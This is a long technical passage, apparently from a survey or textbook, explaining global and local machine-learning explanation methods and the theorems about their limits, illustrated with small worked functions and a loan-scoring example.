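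All the rows are correct, but they answer different questions. The gradient shows which feature changes the model's output more when adjusted slightly, and the last row shows why this case scored higher than (0, 1). Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share their reference and other settings. Methods often disagree on real models too, so a list of scores is nearly impossible to interpret without its settings.

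Explanations sometimes disagree because one of them is wrong. LIME run with too few samples, or an integral approximated with too few points, gives an inaccurate estimate of the quantity it is meant to compute. The freedom to choose a reference can also be abused. A bank that did not want to mention postcode could compare every refused applicant with an approved one from the same postcode, so that the contribution of postcode would always be exactly zero. Each explanation letter would be accurate, and an applicant could notice the problem only if the bank disclosed the reference.

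### What one explanation leaves open about other inputs

The slope for x₁ is 5 at (1, 1) and 1 at (0, 0). Wherever x₂ is −1, the slope is −3, so raising x₁ lowers the output. Someone who concluded from the explanation that "x₁ increases the score" would be wrong about every input where x₂ is −1.

Different models can also produce the same explanation. The function 5x₁ + 6x₂ − 4 has the same output and gradient at (1, 1) as the original, but it returns −4 at (0, 0), where the original returns 0. The function 3x₁ + 4x₂ has the same output and Shapley values at (1, 1) as the original, with (0, 0) as the reference, but it returns 3 at (1, 0), where the original returns 1. Günther and colleagues prove theorems about how little such explanations reveal when the model could be almost any function.

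A counterfactual shows the model's output for one more input, but not for the inputs around it. Anchors give the most information about other inputs, because each anchor is a rule that specifies the region where it applies. But a rule with 95% precision can still have exceptions, and it does not identify them.

For some tasks, only one case matters. *Methods Overview* recommends using local methods to examine the prediction with the largest error and find out whether the case is hard, the label is wrong or the model is inadequate. But a second applicant with the same debt ratio and no late payments cannot use the first applicant's letter to learn why she was refused. The first application may have failed because of the interaction between debt ratio and late payments, so the bank would have to run the method again for the second.

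## Global methods: describing the whole model

A bank can use a global method to learn how its model treats applicants in general, instead of explaining thousands of decisions one at a time. Most global methods run the model on many inputs and average the results, so a reader needs to know what was averaged and which differences cancelled out. *Methods Overview* divides most of the methods that need only the model's outputs into feature-effect methods, which show how the prediction changes with a feature, and feature-importance methods, which rank the features.

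A very small function is enough to show how far these methods can disagree:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂

Each of the two features is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The model's output *f* is 1 when the features match and −1 when they differ. Suppose the model is always right, so the correct answer *y* equals *f*. You can't predict the output better than chance from one feature alone.

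### Permutation importance

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, models that combine many decision trees. The analyst measures the model's average error on a dataset, shuffles the column for one feature so that each case receives another case's value, and measures the error again. The importance of feature *j* is the increase:

PIⱼ = (1/N) Σ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

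Here *L* is the loss, such as the squared error, and the sum runs over all *N* cases.

In the example, the squared error is 0 before shuffling. After shuffling, x₁ has the wrong sign half the time. A wrong sign turns 1 into −1 or the reverse, which is an error of 2 and a squared error of 4, so the average rises to 2. Ignoring both features and always guessing 0 would give a squared error of only 1.

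By symmetry, x₂ also has an importance of 2. The variance of the output is only 1, so these importances are not shares of it. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that, for a perfect model and squared error, permutation importance is the mean squared change in the output when the feature is permuted. With independent features, half of this importance equals the average variance that remains when every other feature is fixed. Here that is the whole output variance for each feature, because the interaction counts in full towards both.

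Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, prefer a ratio, the loss after switching the feature's values between cases divided by the original loss. A value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature, and 2 means that switching doubles the loss. The ratio is undefined when the original loss is zero, but the difference between the two losses can still be calculated. Fisher and colleagues also average over all pairs of cases instead of using one random shuffle, so the result does not depend on which shuffle was drawn.

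Because the measure is an average, it does not show which applicants a feature affects. If postcode decides the outcome for 1% of applicants and has no effect on the rest, its importance will be small. The measure also depends on the correct answers. If the bank's model responds to a feature unrelated to repayment, shuffling that feature may change many people's scores but leave the average error unchanged. An auditor who cares about the scores should therefore measure the change in predictions instead.

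A ranking also describes only one model. Fisher and colleagues therefore compute the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models of a given type that predict almost equally well. They applied this method to COMPAS, whose formula is secret, by studying models that imitate its scores, and concluded that race, sex and their possible stand-ins were probably not the main factors. That conclusion assumes that at least one accurate imitation relies on those features as much as COMPAS does.

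Removing a feature and retraining gives a different quantity. In the example, a model trained without x₁ can do no better than guess 0, so the error rises to 1 instead of 2. Fisher and colleagues point out that this compares two models, so it does not measure how much either one relies on the feature.

### Partial dependence

A partial dependence curve shows the average prediction as one feature varies. To find its height at a debt ratio of 60%, the bank sets every applicant's ratio to 60%, leaves their other features alone, and averages the predictions:

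PDⱼ(x) = (1/N) Σ f(x, xᵢ,₋ⱼ)

where xᵢ,₋ⱼ stands for the other features of applicant *i*. Repeating this for other ratios gives the curve.

In the product example, setting x₁ to 1 gives outputs of 1 and −1 equally often, which average to 0. Setting it to −1 gives the same average, so the curve is flat at zero. Yet the slope of *f* with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is +1 or −1 at every point. Someone reading the curve would call x₁ irrelevant, while permutation importance identifies x₁ and x₂ as the two features the model's accuracy depends on and ranks them equally.

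Both calculations are correct. Partial dependence averages the effects with their signs, so opposite effects cancel. Permutation importance averages the loss in accuracy, and a change in either direction adds to that loss.

The simplest remedy is to draw one curve per case, called an individual conditional expectation curve, before averaging. In the example, half of these curves are the rising line x₁ and half are the falling line −x₁, and the flat curve is their mean. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) note in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* that the individual curves can reveal such differences but do not identify the other feature responsible. The curves can also be hard to read when the interactions are complicated.

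### Correlated features and accumulated local effects

Shuffling and partial dependence both combine one person's value for a feature with other people's values for the remaining features. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy to measure its importance would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The training data contained no pregnant men, so the model's output for them depends on how the learning algorithm extrapolates.

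Hooker and Mentch demonstrated the problem with a simulation in which they knew the correct ranking of the features. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 all had weight 1, and feature 9 had weight 1.2. When all the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models ranked them correctly. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked those two above features 3 to 5, and often above feature 9. The linear models still ranked the features correctly. The distortion therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model, a combination that Hooker and Mentch describe as very common.

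Borgonovo and colleagues found a more extreme case in the Boston Housing data, where the task is to predict house values. For a linear regression with interaction terms, shuffling gave a zoning feature an importance of about 220, although the variance of the house values is only about 84. SHAP also attributed a contribution of 448 to the tax rate for one house that the model valued at 6. SHAP computed that number by running the model on altered versions of the house, and the model predicted −1,000 for one of them. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected.

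Their remedy is to restrict the shuffling so that altered cases still resemble real ones. This reduced the importance of the zoning feature to about 0.7 with one technique, but only to 54 with another. Restricted shuffling also measures a different quantity, the information in a feature that the other features do not carry. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, the correct restricted importance of feature 1 falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when its correlation with feature 2 rises from 0 to 0.9, though its weight in the formula stays the same. An auditor could therefore find a low importance for postcode because income nearly determines it, even if the model relies heavily on postcode.

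For curves, the usual answer to correlation is accumulated local effects, or ALE. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, describes the estimate, which takes four steps:

1. Cut the feature's range into intervals with edges z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on, each containing some of the data.
2. For every case in an interval, move only this feature to the upper edge and then to the lower edge, and record the difference between the two predictions.
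3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, then shift the whole curve so that its mean over the data is zero.

Before the shift, the height of the curve at *x* is

ALEⱼ(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [ f(zₖ, xᵢ,₋ⱼ) − f(zₖ₋₁, xᵢ,₋ⱼ) ]

The outer sum runs over the intervals up to the one containing *x*, and the inner sum over the nₖ cases in interval *k*. The method might change an applicant's debt ratio from 58% to 55% and to 60%, but never to 5%, so the altered applications stay close to real ones.

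Averaging the predictions for real applicants whose ratio is near 60% would mix the effect of income with that of debt if those applicants also tend to have low incomes. Apley illustrates this with f = x₁ + x₂², where the two features are nearly equal. Averaging predictions near a given x₁ produces roughly x₁ + x₁². In the differences that ALE uses, x₂² cancels, which leaves the correct straight line.

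He then fitted a decision tree with 100 end points to 200 cases from this formula. The partial dependence curve was much too high for small x₁, because it included combinations of small x₁ and large x₂ for which there was no training data. The ALE curve stayed close to the truth. ALE also takes less computation, since it needs two model runs per case however many intervals there are, while a partial dependence curve with 50 points needs 50.

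Cancellation also affects ALE. With independent features, the ALE curve for the product x₁x₂ is flat, like the partial dependence curve, because the slopes of +1 and −1 average to zero. If the features instead follow standard normal distributions with correlation ρ, partial dependence is still zero but the ALE curve becomes ½ρ(x₁² − 1). For positive ρ, x₂ tends to have the same sign as x₁, so the slopes are mostly negative where x₁ is negative and mostly positive where x₁ is positive, which makes the curve U-shaped. Apley considers the choice between these two answers largely academic, because nobody should interpret the effect of one feature alone when the interaction is this strong. He recommends plotting both features together.

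An ALE curve also adds up small changes in the model's prediction, each measured on different people. Its rise between debt ratios of 20% and 80% may therefore not match the change in prediction for any single applicant whose ratio rose that far.

### Global surrogates and their fidelity

A global surrogate replaces the curves with a complete simple model. The analyst runs *f* on a dataset, then trains a readable model *g*, such as a short decision tree, to predict the outputs of *f* instead of the true answers. A common fidelity score is the share of the variance in *f* that *g* reproduces:

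R² = 1 − Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

where f̄ is the average output. A score of 1 means that *g* matches *f* on every case, and 0 means that it does no better than the constant f̄.

For x₁x₂, the best linear surrogate is g = 0, which has an R² of 0. A tree that splits on x₁ and then on x₂ has an R² of 1, but tree-fitting software could easily miss it. The software usually chooses one split at a time by how much it reduces the error, and here splitting on either variable first doesn't reduce the error at all. A low R² may therefore be due to a poor search rather than a model that is hard to describe simply.

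Adding a model's feature-effect curves together also produces a surrogate. In *Effector*, Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024) compute R² for this sum. For a neural network that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, one curve per feature reproduces 70.3% of the variance. This rises to 90.2% when the software draws separate curves for different conditions, such as working and non-working days. They conclude that a user who studies the result understands 90.2% of the model's behaviour.

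That reading is too generous, because R² summarizes the fit over the whole dataset and does not show where the unexplained tenth of the variance lies. It could be spread evenly or come from large errors on a few unusual days. Scoring each kind of day separately would show which.

### Concepts and features inside a network

Pixels and words are poor units for describing a whole model. The top-left pixel shows something different in every photograph, so a curve for it would mean little. For neural networks, researchers can instead look for patterns in the activations.

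One approach starts from a concept a person chooses. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, an analyst collects striped pictures and random pictures without stripes, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations *h* at one layer. She then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector *v* is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures.

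The next step measures whether the network's output responds to that direction. For each zebra picture, the analyst computes

S(x) = ∇ₕ y · v

where ∇ₕ y is the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the activations. If S(x) is positive, pushing the activations slightly towards "striped" raises the score. A widely used summary, the TCAV score, is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. Because a random direction can also produce a high share by chance, the analyst repeats the procedure with random pictures in place of the striped ones and compares the results.

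The share depends only on signs, so a tiny sensitivity counts as much as a large one. The share can also hide an interaction. If we treat the two features of x₁x₂ as activations and x₁ as the concept, S(x) equals x₂, which is positive half the time. The resulting score of one half looks like the score for a meaningless direction. The vector also depends on the example pictures, so if most of the striped objects stood on grass, it may partly represent grass.

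Sparse autoencoders do not require the analyst to name concepts beforehand. They address a problem with describing a network neuron by neuron, which would be confusing because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. Smart and Kasirzadeh mention a language-model neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

A layer with two neurons can represent three patterns if it stores them as three directions 120 degrees apart, for example (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the second pattern is present, both neurons change. A more readable description of the same activations is (0, 1, 0), which means "pattern two and nothing else". A sparse autoencoder learns to translate activations into descriptions of this kind. It is a separate small network that computes

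z = max(0, Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

The list *z* has many more entries than *h*, and ĥ is the attempt to rebuild *h* from that list. Training chooses the weights *W* and offsets *b* to minimise the average, over many inputs, of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zₖ|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises large or numerous active entries, so most entries of *z* are zero for any one input. The original network does not change. Analysts then inspect the inputs that activate an entry most strongly and give that entry a label, such as "legal language".

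In the three-pattern example, an autoencoder can use the three directions as the rows of Wₑ and the columns of W_d, with no offsets. It then recovers any single pattern exactly. But if the first two patterns occur together, it gives each only half its proper strength, so the method relies on few patterns being present at once.

Because the training loss is averaged over inputs, leaving out a pattern that occurs once in a million inputs barely increases it, so the list may omit such a pattern even if it matters for safety. The list also depends on the analyst's choice of λ and the length of *z*. Labels based on the strongest examples may not fit the weaker ones. A listed feature helps to rebuild the activations, but the network's output may not depend on it. To find out whether it does, the analyst has to change the feature and observe the output. Researchers also test the method on networks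 where they know the right features.

### From local explanations to a global one

The bank can also describe the model indirectly, by explaining many individual predictions and combining the results. If it averages them, positive and negative values can cancel. For x₁x₂, the Shapley value of x₁, measured against the average output, is half the output, so it is +½ for two of the four possible inputs and −½ for the other two. The plain average is 0, which again makes x₁ look irrelevant. The average of the absolute values is ½, which shows that x₁ matters but not in which direction. Global SHAP importance normally uses absolute values to avoid this cancellation.

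A SHAP dependence plot keeps more of the information by showing each case as a dot, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. In the example, dots appear at both +½ and −½ at each value of x₁, and colouring them by x₂ would show that x₂ determines the sign once x₁ is known. Herbinger and colleagues caution that such patterns become hard to see when several features interact.

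Another option is to show a few representative cases. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a procedure for selecting them along with LIME. It weights each feature by its importance across all the local explanations, then picks cases one at a time to maximize the total weight of the features they display. This is meant to avoid showing many cases that illustrate the same point. But the procedure ignores how the displayed features affect the prediction. If the model is x₁x₂, one local explanation that includes both features already covers everything, so the procedure gains nothing by adding a case in which x₁ has the opposite effect.

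A third approach divides the inputs into regions where a simple description is accurate. Visani, Stanzione and Garreau (2024), in *GLEAMS*, start by running the model on points spread evenly over the whole range of inputs. Their method then cuts the range into boxes and fits a linear model in each. It stops cutting a box when the linear model's R² exceeds 0.95 or too few points remain. For a local explanation, the user looks up the box containing the case and reads its coefficients, with no further runs of the original model. The global importance of feature *j* is

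Iⱼ = Σ (volume of box R / total volume) · |coefficient of j in R|

GLEAMS assumes continuous features, so let x₁ and x₂ now take any value between −1 and 1. Cutting the square at zero in both directions gives four boxes. In the box where both features are positive, the best linear fit to x₁x₂ is ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ¼. Its R² is 6/7, or about 0.86, so the method would cut further. Even these four boxes show that x₁ raises the output where x₂ is positive and lowers it where x₂ is negative. Each feature has an importance of ½ because the method averages the absolute values of its coefficients, which would average to 0 if their signs were kept.

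The boxes also show how far each local explanation extends, which LIME does not. But weighting by volume gives an empty box as much influence as a crowded one of the same size. GLEAMS also has the problem that ALE was designed to avoid, because points spread evenly over the whole range will include impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old applicant with a 30-year-old account.

GLEAMS had mixed results when Visani and colleagues tested how well the sizes of feature scores matched the loss associated with each feature. On wine data, it did better than LIME and SHAP but worse than partial dependence. For a neural network trained on house sales, its rank correlation within boxes was −0.19, compared with 0.82 for SHAP. They attribute such failures to the larger number of features and expect that more sample points would help.

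Regional effect methods, such as *REPID* (2022) and the later framework by Herbinger and colleagues, instead choose splits that create regions where the individual curves are similar. For x₁x₂, a single split on x₂ separates the rising lines from the falling ones, although that split would bring no benefit in an ordinary tree. In the bicycle data, the average curve for the hour of the day mixes two commuting peaks on working days with a single leisure peak on other days. Gkolemis and colleagues report that splitting this curve alone adds 18.7 percentage points to the explained variance. Their software keeps a split only if it improves the overall fidelity by at least one point, which prevents the explanation from growing into hundreds of small regions.

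### Reliable at a point, misleading about the model

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, argue that most explanation methods produce, at best, "locally reliable but globally misleading" accounts of a model. They compare these methods to scientific models. Newtonian physics is accurate enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales, and engineers can use it safely because they know where it fails. A simplified account of a machine-learning model is also useful if people know where it stops being accurate, but those who receive one usually do not learn this.

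The product example shows that this can happen without any approximation error. A loan officer who saw explanations only for cases with x₂ = 1 might conclude that increasing x₁ always increases the output. She would be wrong about half of the inputs, even if she had checked every explanation and found it correct. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that local explanations are not evidence that the model as a whole is trustworthy.

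Conversely, the global statement "On average, x₁ has no effect" is correct but wrong about every individual case. Their point is therefore best taken to be that an explanation should come with the range over which it is valid. Boxes and regional curves partly meet this requirement, though a box can still contain exceptions.

Whether a global or a local description is more useful depends on which of the five aims it serves. Transferability mostly needs a global one. Permutation importance suits this aim because shuffling the debt ratio imitates a future in which the ratio no longer carries any information about repayment. Trustworthiness, in the sense of confidence that the model will act as intended, also concerns the whole range of the model's use. But an officer deciding whether to overrule one score needs to know how the model scored that case.

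When the aim is informativeness, the choice between a local and a global explanation depends on the question. The refused applicant needs a local explanation, and a scientist looking for associations in the data needs a global one. The aim of confidence requires both kinds, because the stability of an explanation is checked at individual points, while the conditions under which the model behaves steadily cover a region of inputs.

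Relying on one kind of explanation is most dangerous when the aim is fairness. Suppose a long account history lowers the predicted risk for one group and raises it for another. The average curve could be flat, and an auditor who saw only that curve would find nothing wrong. Explanations of individual refusals would show the effect, but an applicant who saw only her own could not tell that the model treats the other group differently. The auditor would need to draw a separate curve for each group, and the applicant would still need an explanation of her own case to contest the refusal.

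## Evidence from theory: what has been proved about explanation methods

A worked example can show that an explanation misleads someone about one model, but a theorem applies to every model that satisfies its assumptions. It can therefore establish when an explanation must be right, or that no method could do a certain job. The assumptions matter as much as the conclusion, because a result about all differentiable functions may have little relevance to the one function a bank has trained.

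### What the Shapley axioms settle

Shapley's uniqueness theorem starts from a value function v, which gives an output v(S) for every set S of features. The problem is to divide the difference between v for all the features and v for none of them, subject to four axioms:

- Efficiency: the contributions add up to that difference.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set get the same contribution.
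- Dummy: a feature that makes no difference to any set gets zero.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions under the two.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four. The proof splits v into simple parts, as can be seen with f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₁x₂. At (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, v is 0 with no features, 1 with x₁ alone, 2 with x₂ alone and 7 with both. This v is the sum of three value functions. The first assigns 1 to every set containing x₁, the second assigns 2 to every set containing x₂, and the third assigns 4 only to the set containing both.

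In the part with value 1, x₂ makes no difference, so the dummy axiom gives it zero and efficiency gives x₁ the whole unit. The same reasoning gives x₂ both units in the part with value 2. In the part with value 4, the features are interchangeable, so symmetry gives each a share of 2. Additivity then gives totals of 3 for x₁ and 4 for x₂. Every value function can be split into parts of this kind, and the axioms determine each feature's share in every part.

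The equal split of the 4 units therefore comes from the symmetry axiom, not the model. More importantly, the axioms apply only after someone has chosen v. Sarpong and Commey list three common choices, which replace the missing features with marginal averages, conditional averages or one fixed reference. For the model f = x₁, with data in which x₁ and x₂ are always equal, marginal averaging gave contributions of (0.5, 0) and conditional averaging gave (0.25, 0.25). Both divisions satisfy all four axioms.

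The dummy axiom does not stop the conditional version from crediting x₂, which the model ignores, because the axiom covers only features that never change v, and learning x₂ changes the conditional average. Adding an axiom that gives zero to any feature missing from the model's formula would exclude conditional averaging, but it would assume that the user wants to know what the model uses rather than what a feature reveals. Günther and colleagues credit Kumar and colleagues (2020) with further examples in which complex dependencies between features make Shapley values misrepresent the features' contributions.

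When features are independent, the two averages agree, but other problems remain. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, find that Shapley values and LIME cannot reliably detect locally important features even with independent features and exact computation. For example, suppose a model returns 5 when x₁ = 1 and 4x₂ when x₁ = 0, and the two features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. At (1, 1), changing x₂ alone leaves the output at 5. The Shapley values are 1 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. x₂ receives 0.5 because it comes first in half of the orders, and learning that it is 1 then raises the average output from 3.5 to 4.5. A reader who took the 0.5 to mean that x₂ affected this prediction would be wrong, even though the calculation satisfies every axiom.

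### Guarantees for linear and additive models

For simple models, theorists have proved that popular methods return the right numbers. An additive model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, so it has no interactions:

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d)

With marginal averaging, the SHAP value of feature *j* is exactly

φⱼ = gⱼ(xⱼ) − E[gⱼ(Xⱼ)]

which is the feature's own term minus the average of that term over the population. The reason is that adding feature *j* to any set replaces the average of gⱼ with its actual value and changes nothing else. The increase is the same in every order, so averaging over the orders has no effect. If the debt ratio enters a risk score as 0.3 times the ratio, an applicant at 80% in a population that averages 50% gets 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.09.

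Garreau and von Luxburg proved in 2020 that LIME also recovers the coefficients of a linear model. In the on/off version of LIME, switching off feature *j* replaces xⱼ with a fixed value rⱼ. If the feature has weight wⱼ in a linear model, this reduces the model's output by wⱼ(xⱼ − rⱼ), whatever the other features are. A linear surrogate can therefore match the model perfectly, and its coefficient for the feature must be that product. The width of the neighbourhood does not matter, because a fit with no error anywhere is the best fit under any weighting. The result assumes that LIME is allowed to use all the features and draws enough samples.

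These guarantees are useful because a method that gave wrong answers for a linear model would be hard to trust on any other model. Günther and colleagues call the results "reassuring sanity checks". But a bank with a linear model can read the weights directly and needs no explanation method. The guarantee for LIME also does not hold when features interact. With the term 4x₁x₂ in the model, LIME's coefficient for x₁ ranged from 3 to 5 depending on the neighbourhood.

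### Explanation as local approximation

Han and colleagues (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer an account of what attribution methods have in common when the model is not linear. They show that eight popular methods all solve the same problem. Each approximates the model near *x* with a simple function *g*, and the methods differ only in the neighbourhood and in the loss that measures the mismatch:

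choose *g* to minimise E[ loss(f, g, z) ], with z drawn from the neighbourhood of x

The eight methods are LIME, a variant called C-LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion (removing one feature at a time), plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. LIME is already defined as a problem of this form. Integrated gradients takes this form when the loss compares slopes instead of outputs. The single slope that minimises the average squared difference from the slopes along a line is their mean, and integrated gradients computes this mean before multiplying by the distance.

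Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem, that no method is best in every neighbourhood. The two-feature function shows why. The gradient, LIME with equal weights and Kernel SHAP each yield a plane, and the table gives each plane's mean squared error over three sets of inputs.

| Plane | All four corners | (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) and (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient: 5x₁ + 6x₂ − 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
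| LIME, equal weights: 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kernel SHAP: 3x₁ + 4x₂ | 2 | 2.67 | 0 |

Each plane does best in one column. Unless the model is itself a plane, every plane differs from it at some inputs, and a user who cares about those inputs would do better with a different plane.

A claim such as "LIME is more faithful than SHAP" is therefore incomplete without a specified neighbourhood. Han and colleagues recommend choosing the method that is most faithful to the model, but the user still has to decide where faithfulness matters. A low error would be of little use if most of the neighbourhood consisted of impossible applicants. The framework does not cover counterfactuals and anchors, which do not approximate the model with a simple function.

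### Opposite behaviour, same attribution

An approximation can be accurate on average over a wide neighbourhood and still be wrong about the effects of small changes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves how severe this error can be for methods that are complete (another name for efficient) and linear. A method is linear if its attribution for a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of its attributions for each model. SHAP with marginal averaging and integrated gradients have both properties.

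In the theorem, φ can be any number and *g* any pattern for how the output changes with feature *j* near *x*. If the class of possible models is rich enough, it contains one that follows *g* exactly in that neighbourhood and for which every complete and linear method gives feature *j* the attribution φ. The attribution therefore does not restrict how the output changes with feature *j* near *x*.

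A one-feature example illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose debt ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and an applicant with a ratio of 50% has a score of 0.31. In model A, the score rises from 0.26 at a ratio of 45% to 0.36 at 55%. In model B, it falls from 0.36 to 0.26 over the same interval. Outside that interval, both models return about 0.177, so their average score is 0.19. Because there is only one feature, completeness alone fixes its contribution at 0.31 − 0.19 = 0.12 in both models. Yet paying off a little debt would lower the applicant's score under model A and raise it under model B.

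A test based only on the number 0.12 cannot tell these models apart. If it returns "rising" with probability *p*, it is right about A with probability *p* and about B with probability 1 − *p*. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that such a test can do no better than random guessing. Models that are identical near the applicant can also receive different attributions. If model A returned 0.4 outside the interval instead of 0.177, its average would be 0.391 and the contribution would change from 0.12 to about −0.08, even though the model would be the same near the applicant.

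Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that an attribution is a summary, so one can always find two models with the same attribution. They add that this attribution may be compatible with every local behaviour, including opposite ones. Their theorem concerns what a user can conclude from methods that are complete and linear. Sarpong and Commey are wrong to describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, since Shapley values are both complete and linear. The plain gradient, which is not complete, correctly distinguishes the local behaviour of models A and B, since it is positive for A and negative for B.

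Attributions can also fail for much simpler models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contrasts its theorems with those of Bilodeau and colleagues and reports that a single group of correlated features is enough to make individual scores inadequate. The product x₁x₂ illustrates the difficulty. At (1, 1), with reference (0, 0), each feature gets a score of ½, but removing either one lowers the output by 1. A single score of 1 for the pair, lost if either feature is missing, would be correct. *Sum-of-Parts* proves a positive result for scores given to groups of features, but someone still has to find the right groups, and 20 features can form over a million groups.

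### Recourse against robustness

The applicant who wants to know which way to change her debt ratio is looking for recourse, a change that would get her a better decision. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) call an attribution method recourse sensitive if its weights point towards a change that gives the user what she wants, as specified by a utility function. A method is robust if a small change in the input never causes a large change in the weights. They prove that, in general, no method can have both properties.

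For example, suppose a bank approves loans repaid within two years and loans that run for more than four, but refuses terms in between. Applicants are willing to change the term by at most 1.2 years. Someone who asked for 2.1 years can succeed only by shortening the loan, so the explanation's weight for the term must be negative. Someone who asked for 3.9 years can succeed only by lengthening it, so the weight must be positive. If the weight changes continuously from one applicant to the next, it must be zero somewhere between 2.8 and 3.2 years. An applicant at that point could succeed by changing the term in either direction, but a weight of zero doesn't indicate either change.

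Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. The theorem also covers counterfactuals, because one can treat the suggested change as an attribution. In the example, the nearest counterfactual switches abruptly at three years, from shortening the loan to lengthening it.

The result applies even to ordinary models, because it requires only a refused region with two ways out. If the score only ever rose with the term, there would be one way out and no conflict. But the theorem is less damaging than its title suggests. The switch at three years correctly reflects the applicant's options, so a sudden change in an explanation is not always a fault. Fokkema and colleagues suggest letting a method return a set of attributions, which in this case would show the applicant that either change would work. Giving several counterfactuals, as Wachter and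 colleagues advise, has the same effect.

### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation tells its reader anything about the model beyond the prediction. They start with a class F of functions that the model might be, given what the reader knows. F_predict contains the functions in F that match the model's output at *x*, and F_explain contains those that also match its explanation. They call the explanation informative if F_explain has lower Rademacher complexity than F_predict.

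To calculate this complexity, draw *n* inputs x₁, …, xₙ at random, toss a coin to label each one σᵢ = +1 or −1, and find the function in the class that agrees best with the labels. The complexity is the average agreement over many repetitions:

Rₙ(F) = E[ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

If outputs lie between −1 and 1, complexity ranges from 0, for a class with one function, to 1, for a class that can fit any labels. The class of constant functions has complexity ½ for two inputs, because the best constant scores 1 when the two random labels agree and 0 when they differ, and these cases are equally likely.

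Under this definition, some explanations that would pass other criteria are uninformative. An explanation that repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful, but it rules out only functions that the prediction had already ruled out. The same is true of an explanation that always names the applicant's largest feature value. A less obvious example is the gradient of a decision tree, which is zero almost everywhere because the tree's output is constant within each region. A zero gradient rules out only those trees with a boundary running exactly through *x*. The remaining trees can fit random labels as well as before, so the explanation is uninformative.

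#### Gradients

If the reader knows that the model is linear, its output and gradient at one point determine it completely. But Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1. For any sample of random inputs and labels, we can start with the function in F_predict that fits them best and bend it until its gradient at *x* matches the explanation. We bend it only in a region around *x* small enough to contain none of the sampled inputs, so the bent function fits the labels equally well, and it belongs to F_explain. The same argument works for polynomials of unlimited degree.

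Nearly linear models can have this problem too. The function x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its slope varies between −9 and 11. The gradient at one point would reflect the small oscillation, not the overall trend. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for the class of all functions that stay within a fixed small distance of a linear one.

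The gradient becomes informative if its size has a known limit and it changes between any two points by at most β times the distance between them. A limit on its size alone is not enough. The second condition limits curvature, so a prediction based on the gradient at *x* can be wrong by at most ½βr² at a distance *r* from *x*. With β = 2, the prediction is within 0.01 of the true value at distance 0.1.

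Alternatively, an explanation can come with a guarantee. Günther and colleagues define a locally stable explanation as an explanation plus a radius and a limit on how fast the explanation changes within that radius. Gradients with this guarantee are informative even if the reader knows only that the model is differentiable and its gradient is bounded.

#### SHAP

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP with marginal averaging is also uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, even though SHAP averages over a large part of the input space. By efficiency, the SHAP values at *x* and the prediction together reveal the model's average output, but the values otherwise depend only on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with *x*. A deep enough tree can fit a random sample using tiny regions that avoid all those inputs and hardly affect the average. The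 rest of the tree can still produce the required SHAP values.

The same holds for additive models whose component functions are trees of any depth, even though SHAP recovers the contributions of an additive model exactly. The two results are compatible because the value 0.09 for the debt ratio correctly gives the height of that component at 80%, relative to its average, but does not determine its height at 79%.

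If the reader knows a limit K on the depth of a single tree, SHAP becomes informative for large enough samples. Such a tree has at most 2ᴷ leaves. Once a random sample includes points from every leaf, the tree's average output is fixed and may differ from the average revealed by SHAP.

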